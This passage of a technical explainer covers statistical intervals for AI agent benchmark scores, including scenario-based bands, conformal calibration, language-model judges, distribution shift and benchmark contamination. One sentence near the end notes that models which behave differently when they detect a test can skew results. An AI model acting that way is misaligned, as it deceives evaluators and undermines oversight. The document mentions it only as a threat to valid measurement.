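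The evaluator might get an even narrower band by searching for the best 45 tasks to drop. Campi and colleagues' exact search removes one support point at a time and follows every branch, which for 45 tasks could require solving around 10²⁴ linear programs. Their greedy version is easy to run. At each step, it removes the point whose removal narrows the band most.

Choosing freely which tasks to discard weakens the guarantee, because the evaluator is in effect comparing many bands and keeping the one that looks best on this benchmark. If all the discarded tasks lie outside the final band, a general bound holds however they were chosen, but it multiplies the binomial tail by C(k + d − 1, k). For 45 discarded tasks and d = 3, this factor is 1,081, and the bound at 99% confidence rises from about 13% to about 16%. Lützow and colleagues state a matching bound on the average, which multiplies 48/501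 by the same factor and so exceeds 1.

These are differences between guarantees. A greedy search may well produce a band that covers as much as the batch rule's band, but an evaluator would need a better theorem to show this from the same 500 tasks.

### Bands with the same reliability for every distribution

For most interval predictor models, the binomial tail is only an upper bound, and the true distribution of V depends on the data. Garatti, Campi and Carè (2019) proved in *On a class of interval predictor models with universal reliability* that the bound is exact for a band of constant half-width around a linear combination of basis functions. The agent's band is of this type, so if human time and score have a joint probability density, V follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 498, whatever that density is.

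The proof considers j further tasks. With probability one, exactly three of the N + j tasks support the band fitted to all of them. The j new tasks all fall inside the band fitted to the first N only if none of them is among those three, which has probability

C(N + j − 3, j) / C(N + j, j).

For j = 1 and N = 500, this is 498/501, the average coverage. The probabilities for all j determine the distribution of V.

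Because the law is exact, it also shows how conservative the band is. Garatti and colleagues fitted a curve with seven coefficients to 250 simulated points and found that coverage was almost certainly between 90% and 99.6%. The law depends on the number of basis functions but not on which ones are used. In the same example, replacing powers of x with sines and cosines reduced the band's half-width from 0.55 to 0.39 without changing the distribution of coverage.

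An evaluator who tries several sets of basis functions and keeps the narrowest band has to account for that choice in the guarantee. The simplest way is a union bound, which adds up each candidate's probability of failing. To have 99% confidence in whichever of ten bands they pick, the evaluator needs 99.9% confidence in each. If each band has three unknowns, this raises the bound on V from 1.7% to 2.2%.

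Garatti and colleagues also describe a simpler way to narrow the band, which keeps the centre line and reduces the half-width to the ℓ-th largest distinct error. For a straight line, the average violation probability is then exactly (ℓ + 2)/(N + 1), so ℓ = 46 gives the same 48/501 as discarding 45 tasks in batches. But outliers still affect the centre line. After the browser crash, it sits 0.225 too low, and if the other scores are spread evenly across their band, the half-width falls only from 0.475 to about 0.43. Refitting after each batch works much better here.

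### Tied scores

Rubric scores do not have a density. An agent marked on four equally weighted criteria can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many tasks will tie. The tasks still differ in x, because human time is continuous, but a flat band can touch dozens of them at once. If the band covers the whole scale, every task with a score of 0 or 1 lies on an edge. Removing any one of these tasks usually leaves the band unchanged, so there may be no support points.

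Such a problem is called degenerate. The bounds for a band that contains all the data still hold, but Garatti and colleagues' exact law does not, and neither does the assumption behind Romao and colleagues' discarding rule.

The evaluator can break the ties by adding a small random number, say between −0.01 and 0.01, to every score. They then fit the band to the altered scores and widen it by 0.01 on each side. Whenever the band before widening contains a new altered score, the widened band contains the original score.

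This restores the guarantee but cannot make the band informative. If the agent scores 0 on 60 tasks and 1 on another 60, and both groups are spread over all lengths, discarding 45 tasks will still leave zeros and ones mixed across the lengths, so the band will cover almost the whole scale.

### More coefficients, and counting support points after the fit

Each extra basis function adds at least one unknown. With 500 tasks and a constant half-width, each extra function raises the bound on average violation by 1/501, or 0.2 percentage points. That is a small increase to accept if the new function follows a real bend in the data, such as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. In a simulation by Campi and colleagues, switching from a quadratic to a cubic curve reduced the average half-width from 0.41 to 0.27, while the coverage they could guarantee with 99.9%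 confidence fell from 92% to 90%.

Flexible coefficient sets cost more. An ellipsoid with ten basis functions has 66 unknowns, so the bound on average violation is 66/501, or 13%, and the bound at 99% confidence is 17%. The fitted band may have far fewer than 66 support points, though, and the evaluator can count them after the fit. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present free software that does this for convex problems. It looks for the smallest list of data points that reproduces the solution on its own. If the list has s points and s < N, then with confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

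(β/N) Σ_{i=s}^{N−1} C(i, s) t^(i−s) = C(N, s) t^(N−s).

If 20 of the 500 tasks determine the ellipsoid's band, the bound at 99% confidence is 7.7% instead of 17%. Counting these tasks afterwards gives a looser bound when d is already small. For the agent's straight band with s = 3, the bound is 2.6%, compared with 1.7% from the formula that uses d = 3 in advance. The upper bound remains valid for degenerate problems. It also remains valid if the software lists more tasks than necessary, because a larger s only raises the bound.

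Counting the support points matters most for neural networks, because their fit is not convex. Helly's theorem therefore does not apply, and the number of unknowns no longer limits the number of support points. The theory still extends to non-convex problems if the evaluator counts the support points after training. To check a candidate list of support points, the evaluator must retrain the network on those tasks alone and get the same band. If training depends on random starting weights or the order of the data, retraining will rarely reproduce the band unless the evaluator fixes both. Even then, the shortest list the evaluator can find may include most of the benchmark, which makes the bound too high to be useful.

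## Calibrating an existing score predictor with conformal prediction

The guarantee of an interval predictor model weakens as the model gains parameters, and a neural network can have so many that no guarantee remains. Conformal prediction avoids this by fitting the predictor on one set of data and setting the margin around it on another. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the predictor can be a straight line, a neural network or a prompted language model.

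### The split recipe

Most users apply split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Fit a predictor f to one set of scored tasks.
2. Compute the error |y_i − f(x_i)| on n other tasks, the calibration set.
3. Sort these errors and take the one of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new task, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

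With the agent's 500 tasks and α = 0.1, q is again the 451st smallest error. If the rank exceeds n, there is no finite margin, so at α = 0.05 the recipe needs at least 19 calibration tasks.

The recipe also works with other measures of error. Angelopoulos and Bates state it for any function s(x, y) that is large when y fits the prediction badly. The interval then contains every y for which s(x, y) is at most q. A poor choice of s, like a poor f, widens the intervals, but the guarantee still holds.

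The Beta distribution of coverage follows from a change of scale. Replace each calibration error by the share of all future errors that are no larger. If errors have a continuous distribution, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is. The coverage of the interval is the 451st smallest of 500 such numbers, which for independent draws follows Beta(451, 50). Its standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points comes from the general formula for a Beta distribution:

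√(451 × 50 / (501² × 502)) ≈ 0.013.

This assumes that f was fitted on earlier data. An evaluator with only the 500 tasks has to split them between fitting and calibration. With 250 tasks for each, q is the 226th smallest error and the standard deviation rises to 1.9 points. The predictor also has less data to learn from, which tends to widen the interval.

If the evaluator tests the interval on 100 fresh tasks, the observed coverage will vary more than the true coverage, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so a result of 85% is within normal variation. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test data, splitting them at random many times and averaging the coverage. An average well below 90% suggests a mistake in the method or the code. However, random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable, so this check cannot show whether deployment tasks differ from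 benchmark tasks.

### Margins that vary with the task

If some scores are much easier to predict than others, a constant margin will be too wide for some and too narrow for others. In *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling*, Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2021) simulated data whose noise grows as x moves away from zero. They used the 51st largest of 2,065 held-out errors as the margin, which guarantees at most a one-in-a-million chance that coverage falls below 95%. This gave a margin of 10.77 at every x. The exact 95% margin, which they could calculate because they chose the noise, runs from 3.4 at x = 0 to 13.4 at the ends of the range, so the constant margin is about three times as wide as necessary in the middle and too narrow at the ends.

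One remedy is to estimate the typical size of the error at each x, call it u(x), and rank the scaled errors |y − f(x)|/u(x). The interval becomes f(x) ± q·u(x). The guarantee holds even if u is a rough estimate, provided it comes from data other than those used to compute the ranked errors.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible, because an estimated standard deviation need not be proportional to the margin that 90% coverage requires. Quantile regression fits a lower curve that 5% of scores should fall below at each task length, and an upper curve that 5% should exceed. Each curve is fitted with different penalties for scores above and below it. For the upper curve, the penalty per unit of distance is 19 times as large for scores above the curve as for scores below it, which pushes the curve up until only about one score in 20 lies above it.

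The fitted curves may be wrong, so the evaluator calibrates them. Writing l(x) and h(x) for the lower and upper curve, the error is

s(x, y) = max(l(x) − y, y − h(x)).

The error is the distance by which a score falls outside the curves, and it is negative for a score between them. Both curves move outwards by q, the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, or inwards if q is negative. Suppose q is 0.04, and the curves run from 0.75 to 0.95 for a ten-minute task and from 0.30 to 0.80 for a two-hour task. The intervals are then 0.71 to 0.99 and 0.26 to 0.84.

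Varying the margin in this way brings coverage on long tasks close to 90% only if the fitted curves are good. Ranking the errors separately for short and long tasks guarantees that coverage on average. If a single margin of 0.25 covers 97.5% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, and the errors in each group are spread evenly upwards from zero, separate ranking gives margins of about 0.23 for short tasks and 0.375 for long ones.

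Because each margin is calculated from fewer tasks, the standard deviation of coverage rises to 1.5 percentage points for short tasks and 3.0 for long ones. But both guarantees hold for any ratio of short to long tasks, as long as the distribution of tasks and scores within each group stays the same. Weighted versions of the ranking extend this to more detailed descriptions of the tasks than short or long.

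An evaluator can combine the two refinements by ranking the quantile-based errors within each group. To look for remaining undercoverage, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest sorting test cases into classes by interval width and reporting the lowest coverage in any class. This measure is noisy when classes are small. With 20 tasks in a class, observed coverage has a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points.

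### Ranking errors as a scenario program

The margin q is also the solution of a very small scenario program. O'Sullivan and colleagues write the ranking step as

minimise q subject to |y_i − f(x_i)| ≤ q for every task i that remains after discarding.

There is one unknown, so d = 1, and the only support point is the task with the largest error. Each round discards the largest remaining error, so after 49 rounds the solution is the 451st smallest error. The scenario bound for k discarded points, (k + d)/(N + 1), is then 50/501, or 9.98%, the same as in the ranking argument. The high-confidence scenario bound likewise becomes the Beta law, and both results are exact when no errors tie.

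Conversely, O'Sullivan and colleagues derive the scenario bound d/(N + 1) from a conformal ranking. They define a point's error as how close it comes to violating its constraint, so the d support points rank highest.

For users of conformal prediction, scenario theory supplies formulas for planning. An evaluator who wants to leave k errors above the margin, with average coverage of at least 1 − α, needs

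n ≥ (k + 1)/α − 1

calibration tasks. For k = 20 and α = 0.1 that is 209 tasks. For 99% confidence in 90% coverage, a simple sufficient formula gives 493. The evaluator must fix k before looking at the errors.

Scenario theory also gives a tighter margin when the user wants confidence in the coverage from one particular calibration set. For 99% confidence in 90% coverage, the binomial tail sets the margin at the 466th smallest of the agent's 500 errors. A rule from the conformal literature sets it at the 485th, because it adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the target level, where δ is the failure probability and n is the number of errors.

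Researchers can in turn apply conformal prediction's freedom to choose the measure of error to scenario theory. O'Sullivan and colleagues also plan to use adaptive conformal methods in scenario optimisation, and to design new conformal methods using scenario guarantees computed after the fit.

### A fitted band or a calibrated predictor

The table compares a straight band of constant width, fitted with the rule that discards support points in batches, with a margin around an existing score predictor f. For the agent, the two methods let the evaluator leave about the same number of tasks outside the interval.

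| | Band fitted to the 500 tasks | Margin calibrated on the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Other data needed | None | Enough to fit f |
| Tasks left outside, for 90% coverage on average | 45 | 49 |
| Tasks left outside, for 90% coverage with 99% confidence | 30 | 34 |
| The same with 66 unknowns in the model | Bound on misses exceeds 10% even with no discards | 34 |

An evaluator who has no earlier data and expects a simple relationship can therefore fit a band to all 500 tasks instead of giving up half of them. With a flexible model, calibration is safer. The evaluator can also combine the two methods by fitting a band with 66 unknowns to one half of the data and then calibrating its edges on the other half, as with quantile curves. The number of unknowns then no longer affects the guarantee.

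Outliers do less harm in calibration because q is set by ranking the errors. The browser crash that nearly doubled the width of the fitted band is one of the 49 errors above the cutoff, so it moves q by at most one rank. An outlier in the data used to fit f can still make f less accurate. The intervals then widen but keep their coverage.

If f is poor, the band is narrower than the interval from basic calibration. The linear program optimizes the band's centre and shape to minimize its width, while basic calibration only adds a constant margin around f's prediction.

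Lützow and colleagues compared conformal prediction, interval predictor models and their own zono-conformal method on ten regression and four classification tasks. For each task they trained 30 neural networks on 75% of the data, calibrated on 10% and tested on 15%, discarding between zero and five outliers. They also calculated the smallest miscoverage that each method could guarantee with 90% confidence:

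| Regression data | Calibration points | Outliers discarded | Conformal | Interval predictor and zono-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (2 outputs) | 77 | 0 | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| Energy (2 outputs) | 77 | 5 | 26.2% | 49.3% |
| Five larger datasets (2 outputs) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Five larger datasets (2 outputs) | 1,000 | 5 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| RF1 (8 outputs) | 900 | 0 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
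| RF1 (8 outputs) | 900 | 5 | 10.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the gap arises because, with two outputs, conformal prediction fits two unknowns while the other methods fit 15. The order reverses on RF1, which has eight outputs, because the conformal method calibrates each output separately and so can discard five points for each one.

On the test data, the zono-conformal sets were generally the smallest, with coverage similar to the other methods. Their advantage was largest when the outputs were correlated, because a zonotope (a symmetric convex shape such as a parallelogram) can follow a correlation, unlike a box. This matters little for an agent with one score per task, since a one-dimensional zonotope is an interval. Lützow and colleagues also left out the more refined conformal methods, which need additional data. Their results are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of extra unknowns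 than of which method gives the narrowest interval for a single score.

### Intervals around a language-model judge

Evaluators often use a language model as a judge, asking it to rate a text from 1 to 5 in place of a human. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to predict an interval for the human rating from the log-probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating. This requires only one run of the judge.

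The experiments covered nine conformal methods and three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The data were two sets of summaries, with 1,600 and 1,400 examples, and four reasoning sets of about 200 each. Each of 30 runs split every set at random into a calibration half and a test half, with a target of 90% coverage. On the summaries, statistical tests showed the size of errors varied with the judge's output, so most of the methods allow the interval width to vary.

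On the larger summary set, SummEval, average coverage for the seven regression methods ranged from about 80% to 95%. The intervals were more informative for some rated qualities than for others. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, one method's intervals had an average width of 0.61 for factual consistency but 2.44 for coherence, which is more than half of the scale. On the small reasoning sets, average coverage ranged from 69% to 99%.

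Sheng and colleagues then rounded the ends of each interval to the nearest possible rating, a step they call boundary adjustment. The table gives the results on e-SNLI, one of the reasoning sets, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge.

| Method | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR (calibrated quantile curves) | 97.4% | 97.7% | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| LVD (gives more weight to similar examples) | 86.0% | 95.5% | 1.91 | 1.91 |
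| R2CCP (predicts a probability for each part of the scale) | 84.5% | 90.2% | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| CHR (builds the interval from a histogram) | 69.7% | 84.6% | 1.22 | 1.18 |

Rounding an endpoint inwards doesn't reduce coverage, because it removes only a stretch that contains no possible rating. Rounding outwards adds a rating, so it can only raise coverage. The average width hardly changes because inward and outward rounding offset each other, but the intervals can contain more ratings. For example, the interval from 3.4 to 4.6 contains one whole-number rating, but after rounding it runs from 3 to 5 and contains three.

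The low coverage before rounding is surprising because the theory guarantees at least 90% on average. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small for good calibration, but a small calibration set makes coverage vary more from split to split without lowering its average. With about 100 calibration examples, the average over 30 random splits should fall within a point or two of 90%. A small calibration set also cannot explain the worst result. With 800 calibration examples from SummEval and GPT-4o mini as judge, one method designed for ordered ratings covered only 14% of the fluency ratings.

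A likelier cause is that most of the methods fitted and calibrated a model on the same examples, which departs from the split recipe. They have to fit a model before calibrating it, and there was no third part of the data for this. Reusing the examples makes the intervals too narrow. It would also explain why coverage rose towards 90% as Sheng and colleagues enlarged the calibration set, since overfitting shrinks with more data. Rounding corrects this problem only by chance, and it left one method in the table at 95.5% coverage and another at 84.6%. To guarantee coverage for rounded intervals, an evaluator should include the rounding in the measure of error before ranking the errors.

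The same applies to rubric scores. If a task has four equally weighted criteria, the interval from 0.35 to 0.85 contains only two possible scores, 0.5 and 0.75. The evaluator can report it as 0.5 to 0.75 without losing coverage.

Sheng and colleagues also found that the midpoint of the interval was closer to the human rating than the judge's own rating was. For fluency with GPT-4o mini, using the midpoint reduced the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Most of this gain probably comes from correcting the judge's bias, since the midpoint's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.33, against 0.32 for an average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities.

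### Predicted scores for long answers

In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) predicted the score an automatic metric would give each long answer, such as a summary, a translation or a piece of code, without access to the reference answer that the metric uses. They also produced 95% intervals for these scores, without a conformal step. Most of the answers came from Llama 3.2 11B. One approach used a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the score from a measure of the model's confidence. The other showed a language-model judge up to 16 scored examples and asked it for a prediction and an interval.

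| Source of the interval | Average coverage (target 95%) |
|---|---|
| Random forest, agreement between three answers to the same question | about 79% |
| Random forest, confidence stated by the model | about 6% or 16%, depending on the prompt |
| Language-model judge | about 44% |

The forest's point predictions were better than these figures suggest. When the forest used agreement between answers, its typical error was 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.22 for the judge. The intervals probably failed because they reflected how much the trees disagreed. Trees can agree closely on the average score for a given confidence level while individual scores vary widely around it. Hsu and colleagues report that another regression model, XGBoost, came much closer to 95% coverage but did worse on other measures.

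Conformal calibration would remove this dependence on the regression model. The evaluator would treat the ends of each interval as quantile estimates, compute how far held-out scores fall outside them, rank these errors, and widen every interval by the error at the rank required for the target coverage. Every dataset had a development set of at least 283 scored answers, which would have been enough. But answers to the same question resemble each other, so the evaluator should calibrate on one answer per question.

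Hsu and colleagues also found that the forest's prediction error stopped falling after about 16 training examples, which makes the method attractive where reference answers are expensive. A 95% conformal interval would need at least 19 more scored answers for calibration, and with exactly 19, the margin would be the largest error among them.

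## Finding out how deployment differs from the benchmark

The intervals so far depend on benchmark and deployment tasks being exchangeable. To see how this can fail, split the joint distribution of task features x and scores y into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) is the mix of tasks, and P(y | x) is the distribution of scores on tasks with features x. Under covariate shift, only P(x) changes. If P(y | x) changes, the same kind of task receives different scores. An evaluator can measure a change in the mix from the tasks alone, but needs scores from deployment to measure a change in P(y | x).

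### What can change

| What changes | Example for the agent | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Long tasks go from 20% to 80% | Covariate shift |
| Score a given task would receive | Users leave out details that the benchmark prompts include | Change in scores given the task |
| Grader | A client gives no credit for work that earns 0.75 on the rubric | Change in scores given the task |
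| Inference settings or tools | The deployed agent has no browser, or a smaller budget of steps | Change in scores given the task |
| Period | New software creates new tasks and changes the right way to do old ones | Both |
| Exposure in training | The model trained on the public benchmark tasks but not on the users' tasks | Change in scores given the task |

The mix of tasks in agent benchmarks differs greatly from the mix of human work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) sorts examples from 43 benchmarks by field of work. Most fall under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3%.

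Users can change the scores even if the questions stay the same. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Language models did well on the scenarios when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group with its usual resources. Some users gave the models incomplete information, and some did not follow good advice.

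The grader and the settings are easier to compare, because the evaluator can look them up in the benchmark and deployment configurations. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the scoring rule and the testing procedure as well as the model. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even if the model stays the same.

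Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on what x records. Suppose the agent averages 0.7 on two-hour coding tasks and 0.3 on two-hour legal tasks. If the benchmark's two-hour tasks are 90% coding and 10% legal, the agent averages 0.66 on them. If deployment's are 25% coding and 75% legal, it averages 0.40. When x records only human time, the agent seems to score differently on the same kind of task. Adding the field of work to x shows that only the mix of tasks has changed, which is a covariate shift.

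### When a change in the mix matters

A different mix of tasks changes the average only if scores differ between kinds of task. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied whether a benchmark's average represents its own subdomains, using 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. For each model, they grouped questions on which it made similar predictions and computed its accuracy a_i in each group. They then gave each group a weight

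p_i proportional to w_i × exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²),

where w_i is the group's share of the questions, μ is the overall accuracy and b reflects the typical spread between groups. Their measure, Harmony, is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum. It is 1 if all groups have equal weight and near 0 if one group has almost all of it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that were very similar to others, which usually raised Harmony. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They also found that the ranking of two models can reverse within a subdomain. On college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B 69.6% to 58.8% overall, but lost 57.1% to 71.4% on special relativity. The special relativity scores match four and five correct answers out of seven, so the reversal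 may be due to chance.

Harmony doesn't reliably indicate how much a new mix of tasks would change the average score, because it also depends on group sizes. If the agent averages 0.7 on short tasks and 0.4 on long ones, its Harmony is 0.39. If it scored equally well on both, changing the mix would not affect its average, but Harmony would be only 0.72 because 80% of the tasks are short. In a benchmark with equal numbers of short and long tasks, Harmony would be 1 no matter how far apart the two averages were.

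The group averages are more useful here, because combining them with the deployment mix gives the agent's drop from 0.64 to 0.46. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside a benchmark's overall accuracy, and regard it as a complement to subdomain results. They note that a benchmark with a high Harmony value may still be contaminated or differ from real use.

### Comparing the tasks with a classifier

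The easiest check needs only a sample of deployment tasks, without scores. The evaluator mixes 500 benchmark tasks with 500 deployment tasks, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two sources apart, and tests it on the other half. If the tasks are exchangeable, any classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. With 500 test tasks, accuracy would exceed 54% by chance less than one time in 20.

For the agent, a classifier given only a task's length category would label short tasks "benchmark" and long tasks "deployment", and would be right 80% of the time. The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower limit on the size of the shift. With equal numbers of tasks from each source, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An accuracy of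 80% therefore means that TV is at least 0.6.

An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, since a better classifier or richer features might still separate the tasks. High accuracy can also be a false alarm. If every benchmark prompt ends with the same formatting instruction, a classifier can use it to distinguish benchmark prompts from deployment prompts perfectly, even though the instruction may not affect scores. The evaluator should therefore check which features the classifier relies on. The classifier also cannot detect when a client starts marking more strictly, because the prompts do not change.

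The result also depends on which deployment sample the evaluator uses. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat log, measuring text similarity instead of training a classifier. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. However, the log represents ordinary use, and these benchmarks are meant to represent attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

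### Looking for tasks without a counterpart

The benchmark contains 100 long tasks, so the evaluator can give them more weight to match deployment, but weighting cannot make up for a kind of task that the benchmark lacks. In Kaur's extreme case, a model fails only on inputs that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of deployment. The model can then complete the test without a failure and still fail almost constantly in use.

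The evaluator can find such gaps by sorting both sets of tasks into the same categories, or by pairing each deployment task with the most similar benchmark task and reading the worst matches. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort tasks into categories from a US government database of occupations. Human annotators checked a sample of its choices and agreed with about 90% of them. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories for fields of work, and SWE-bench alone covered 13%.

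Coarse categories can hide gaps, though. When Wang and colleagues sorted the same examples by general skills, such as getting information, coverage rose to 85.4%. A benchmark may test how an agent finds information in a code repository but never in a set of contracts.

The way a benchmark was built suggests how deployment may differ from it. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, tasks taken from real requests preserve the material people work with, but their coverage depends on the source and the filtering. If the designers kept only tasks that a program can mark, for example, the evaluator should look for deployment tasks that need human judgement.

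This check can also miss rare kinds of task. Even if all 200 randomly drawn deployment tasks have a counterpart in the benchmark, tasks without one could still make up to about 1.5% of deployment, at 95% confidence.

### Scoring a small sample from deployment

Only scores from deployment can reveal a change in P(y | x). Suppose the evaluator draws 50 deployment tasks at random, has the agent attempt them, marks the work as users would and counts how many scores fall outside the interval. If coverage is still 90%, the expected number of misses is 5, and the chance of 10 or more is about 2.5%. If coverage has fallen to 67.5%, as in the example with a single margin for all tasks, the expected number of misses is about 16, and the chance of 10 or more is about 98%.

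The evaluator should then compare deployment scores with benchmark scores within each kind of task. About 40 of the 50 tasks will be long. If the interval covers about 60% of them, as it did on the benchmark, the new mix of tasks is enough to explain the extra misses. If it covers far fewer, the scores on long tasks have also changed.

A sample of fifty tasks will reveal a large problem but often not a moderate one. If coverage has dropped to 85%, the sample produces 10 or more misses only about one time in five. Comparisons within a group are less precise. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average on 40 long deployment tasks can differ from the average on the benchmark's 100 by about 0.11 through chance. A kind of task that makes up 2% of deployment will be absent from 36% of 50-task samples.

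The sample must also be random. If users submit only the tasks they find easy to mark, the sample represents only those tasks. It covers a single period, so detecting later changes requires continuous monitoring.

### Why tasks without scores are not enough

Scoring takes expert time, so evaluators may hope to infer the scores from the deployment tasks alone. A simple counterexample shows why this fails. Suppose the agent scores 0.7 on every short task and 0.4 on every long task in the benchmark, and 0.7 on every short task in deployment. The long deployment tasks could go either way:

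- Case A: the agent scores 0.4 on every long deployment task.
- Case B: the agent scores 0 on every long deployment task.

The deployment average is 0.46 in case A and 0.14 in case B, but the benchmark scores and the deployment tasks are the same in both. Any calculation from these data therefore gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more unscored tasks only makes the estimate of the share of long tasks more precise. The agent's answers aren't enough to tell the cases apart either, because they could also be the same in both. For instance, a new law could make a contract review worthless even though the same review used to be acceptable.

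*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, if nothing is known about a classifier, its accuracy in deployment can be determined only if the benchmark data, the deployment inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fix P(y | x) in deployment. Every method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled data therefore depends on some assumption about the shift.

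An evaluator could use an interval wide enough for both cases, but it may be wider than necessary. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must reach the target coverage for every class. They construct two deployment distributions that need different cutoffs but that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish. Any method that reaches that coverage under both must return larger sets than necessary under one of them.

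The result does not apply if the evaluator can justify an assumption that links the benchmark to deployment, such as covariate shift or a limit on how much the joint distribution of tasks and scores can change. In the example, covariate shift rules out case B. But the unscored tasks fit both cases equally well, so the evaluator needs other knowledge or deployment scores to justify assuming covariate shift.

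### Benchmarks that the model may have seen

A model's exposure to benchmark questions during training is hard to detect because it leaves the questions unchanged. They can reach the model through web pages in its training data, earlier tests on the developer's servers, or training data written by another model that has seen them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when a public benchmark is still usable if the developer may have trained on every item and the evaluator has no new ones.

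Suppose two models give the same answers on all 500 benchmark tasks, but one gets all tasks outside the benchmark right and the other gets them all wrong. The evaluator has to report the same estimate for both, although their true scores differ by the probability that a deployment task is not one of the 500. The estimate is therefore off by at least half that probability for at least one of the models. If deployment tasks almost never repeat benchmark tasks, the error can reach 50 percentage points.

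Talwar proves that, apart from trivial cases, such a benchmark allows accurate evaluation only if a small number of distinct inputs make up most of deployment. A transit agency's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition. Many passengers will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and the chatbot must answer correctly whether or not it saw the question in training. Removing the question from the test to avoid contamination would make the test less representative.

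Even then, an old benchmark needs far more data than a fresh one. For 100 distinct yes/no questions, estimating accuracy within 0.15 with 90% confidence takes about 74,000 draws by Talwar's formula. With fresh questions, it takes 67 by Hoeffding's inequality. Talwar's formula is not the tightest possible, but he shows that in the worst case the required number must grow with the number of distinct inputs, because a model's errors could fall on questions that are more common in deployment than the sample suggests.

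If an evaluator doesn't know how concentrated the inputs are, another of Talwar's methods estimates this from the sample and gives bounds that are valid regardless of the concentration. For the agent, whose 500 tasks are all different, these bounds would cover essentially the whole scale.

The impossibility result allows for a model designed to mislead the evaluator, and ordinary models are less extreme. Scores on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, correlate with scores on GSM1K, a newer set of the same kind. Image classifiers scored lower on new test sets, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A public benchmark may therefore be useful for comparing models, even if it cannot support a guaranteed interval for one model's score.

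The evaluator can check for exposure by writing new tasks to the benchmark's specification and comparing scores on the two sets. A lower score on the new tasks suggests exposure, provided they are no harder. Models that behave differently when they detect a test can create a similar gap between benchmark and deployment. Talwar's theory also assumes the distribution of tasks stays fixed, so even an unexposed benchmark needs the other checks.

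### Is there a deployment distribution?

All these checks compare the benchmark with a deployment distribution. Mukundan and colleagues object that nobody may be able to justify any particular distribution for open-ended conversations with a language model. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the surrounding work. Writing down a probability distribution over all inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. They argue that without a justified link between the distribution and future conversations, a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee.

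The same difficulty affects agents. If an agent handles short tasks well, its users may start giving it longer ones, so the mix of tasks depends on the agent's own performance. A distribution estimated before launch could be out of date within weeks.

One reply is that a limited claim needs only a declared population that others can audit. Suppose a company lists all 3,000 contract reviews that its staff requested between January and March, and names the version of the agent, its tools and the grader. If an evaluator scores 200 reviews drawn at random from the list, those reviews and one more random draw are exchangeable, however the requests came about, so a conformal interval has its stated coverage for the additional review. An auditor can check the claim by scoring more random draws from the list.

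Mukundan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say a bounded workflow may permit a defensible distribution, and they ask regulators to require explicit boundaries for tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. They also want institutions to state in advance which changes, such as a new model or workflow, would require revalidation.

The objection still applies to forecasts, because the guarantee covers January to March and the company wants to know about April. No sampling from the list can show whether April's requests will resemble the earlier ones. Assuming that they will may be reasonable for a contracts department with stable work, but it is much harder to defend for a general chatbot, and Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing specific scenarios and making narrower claims.

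## How much coverage is lost when the interval is used unchanged

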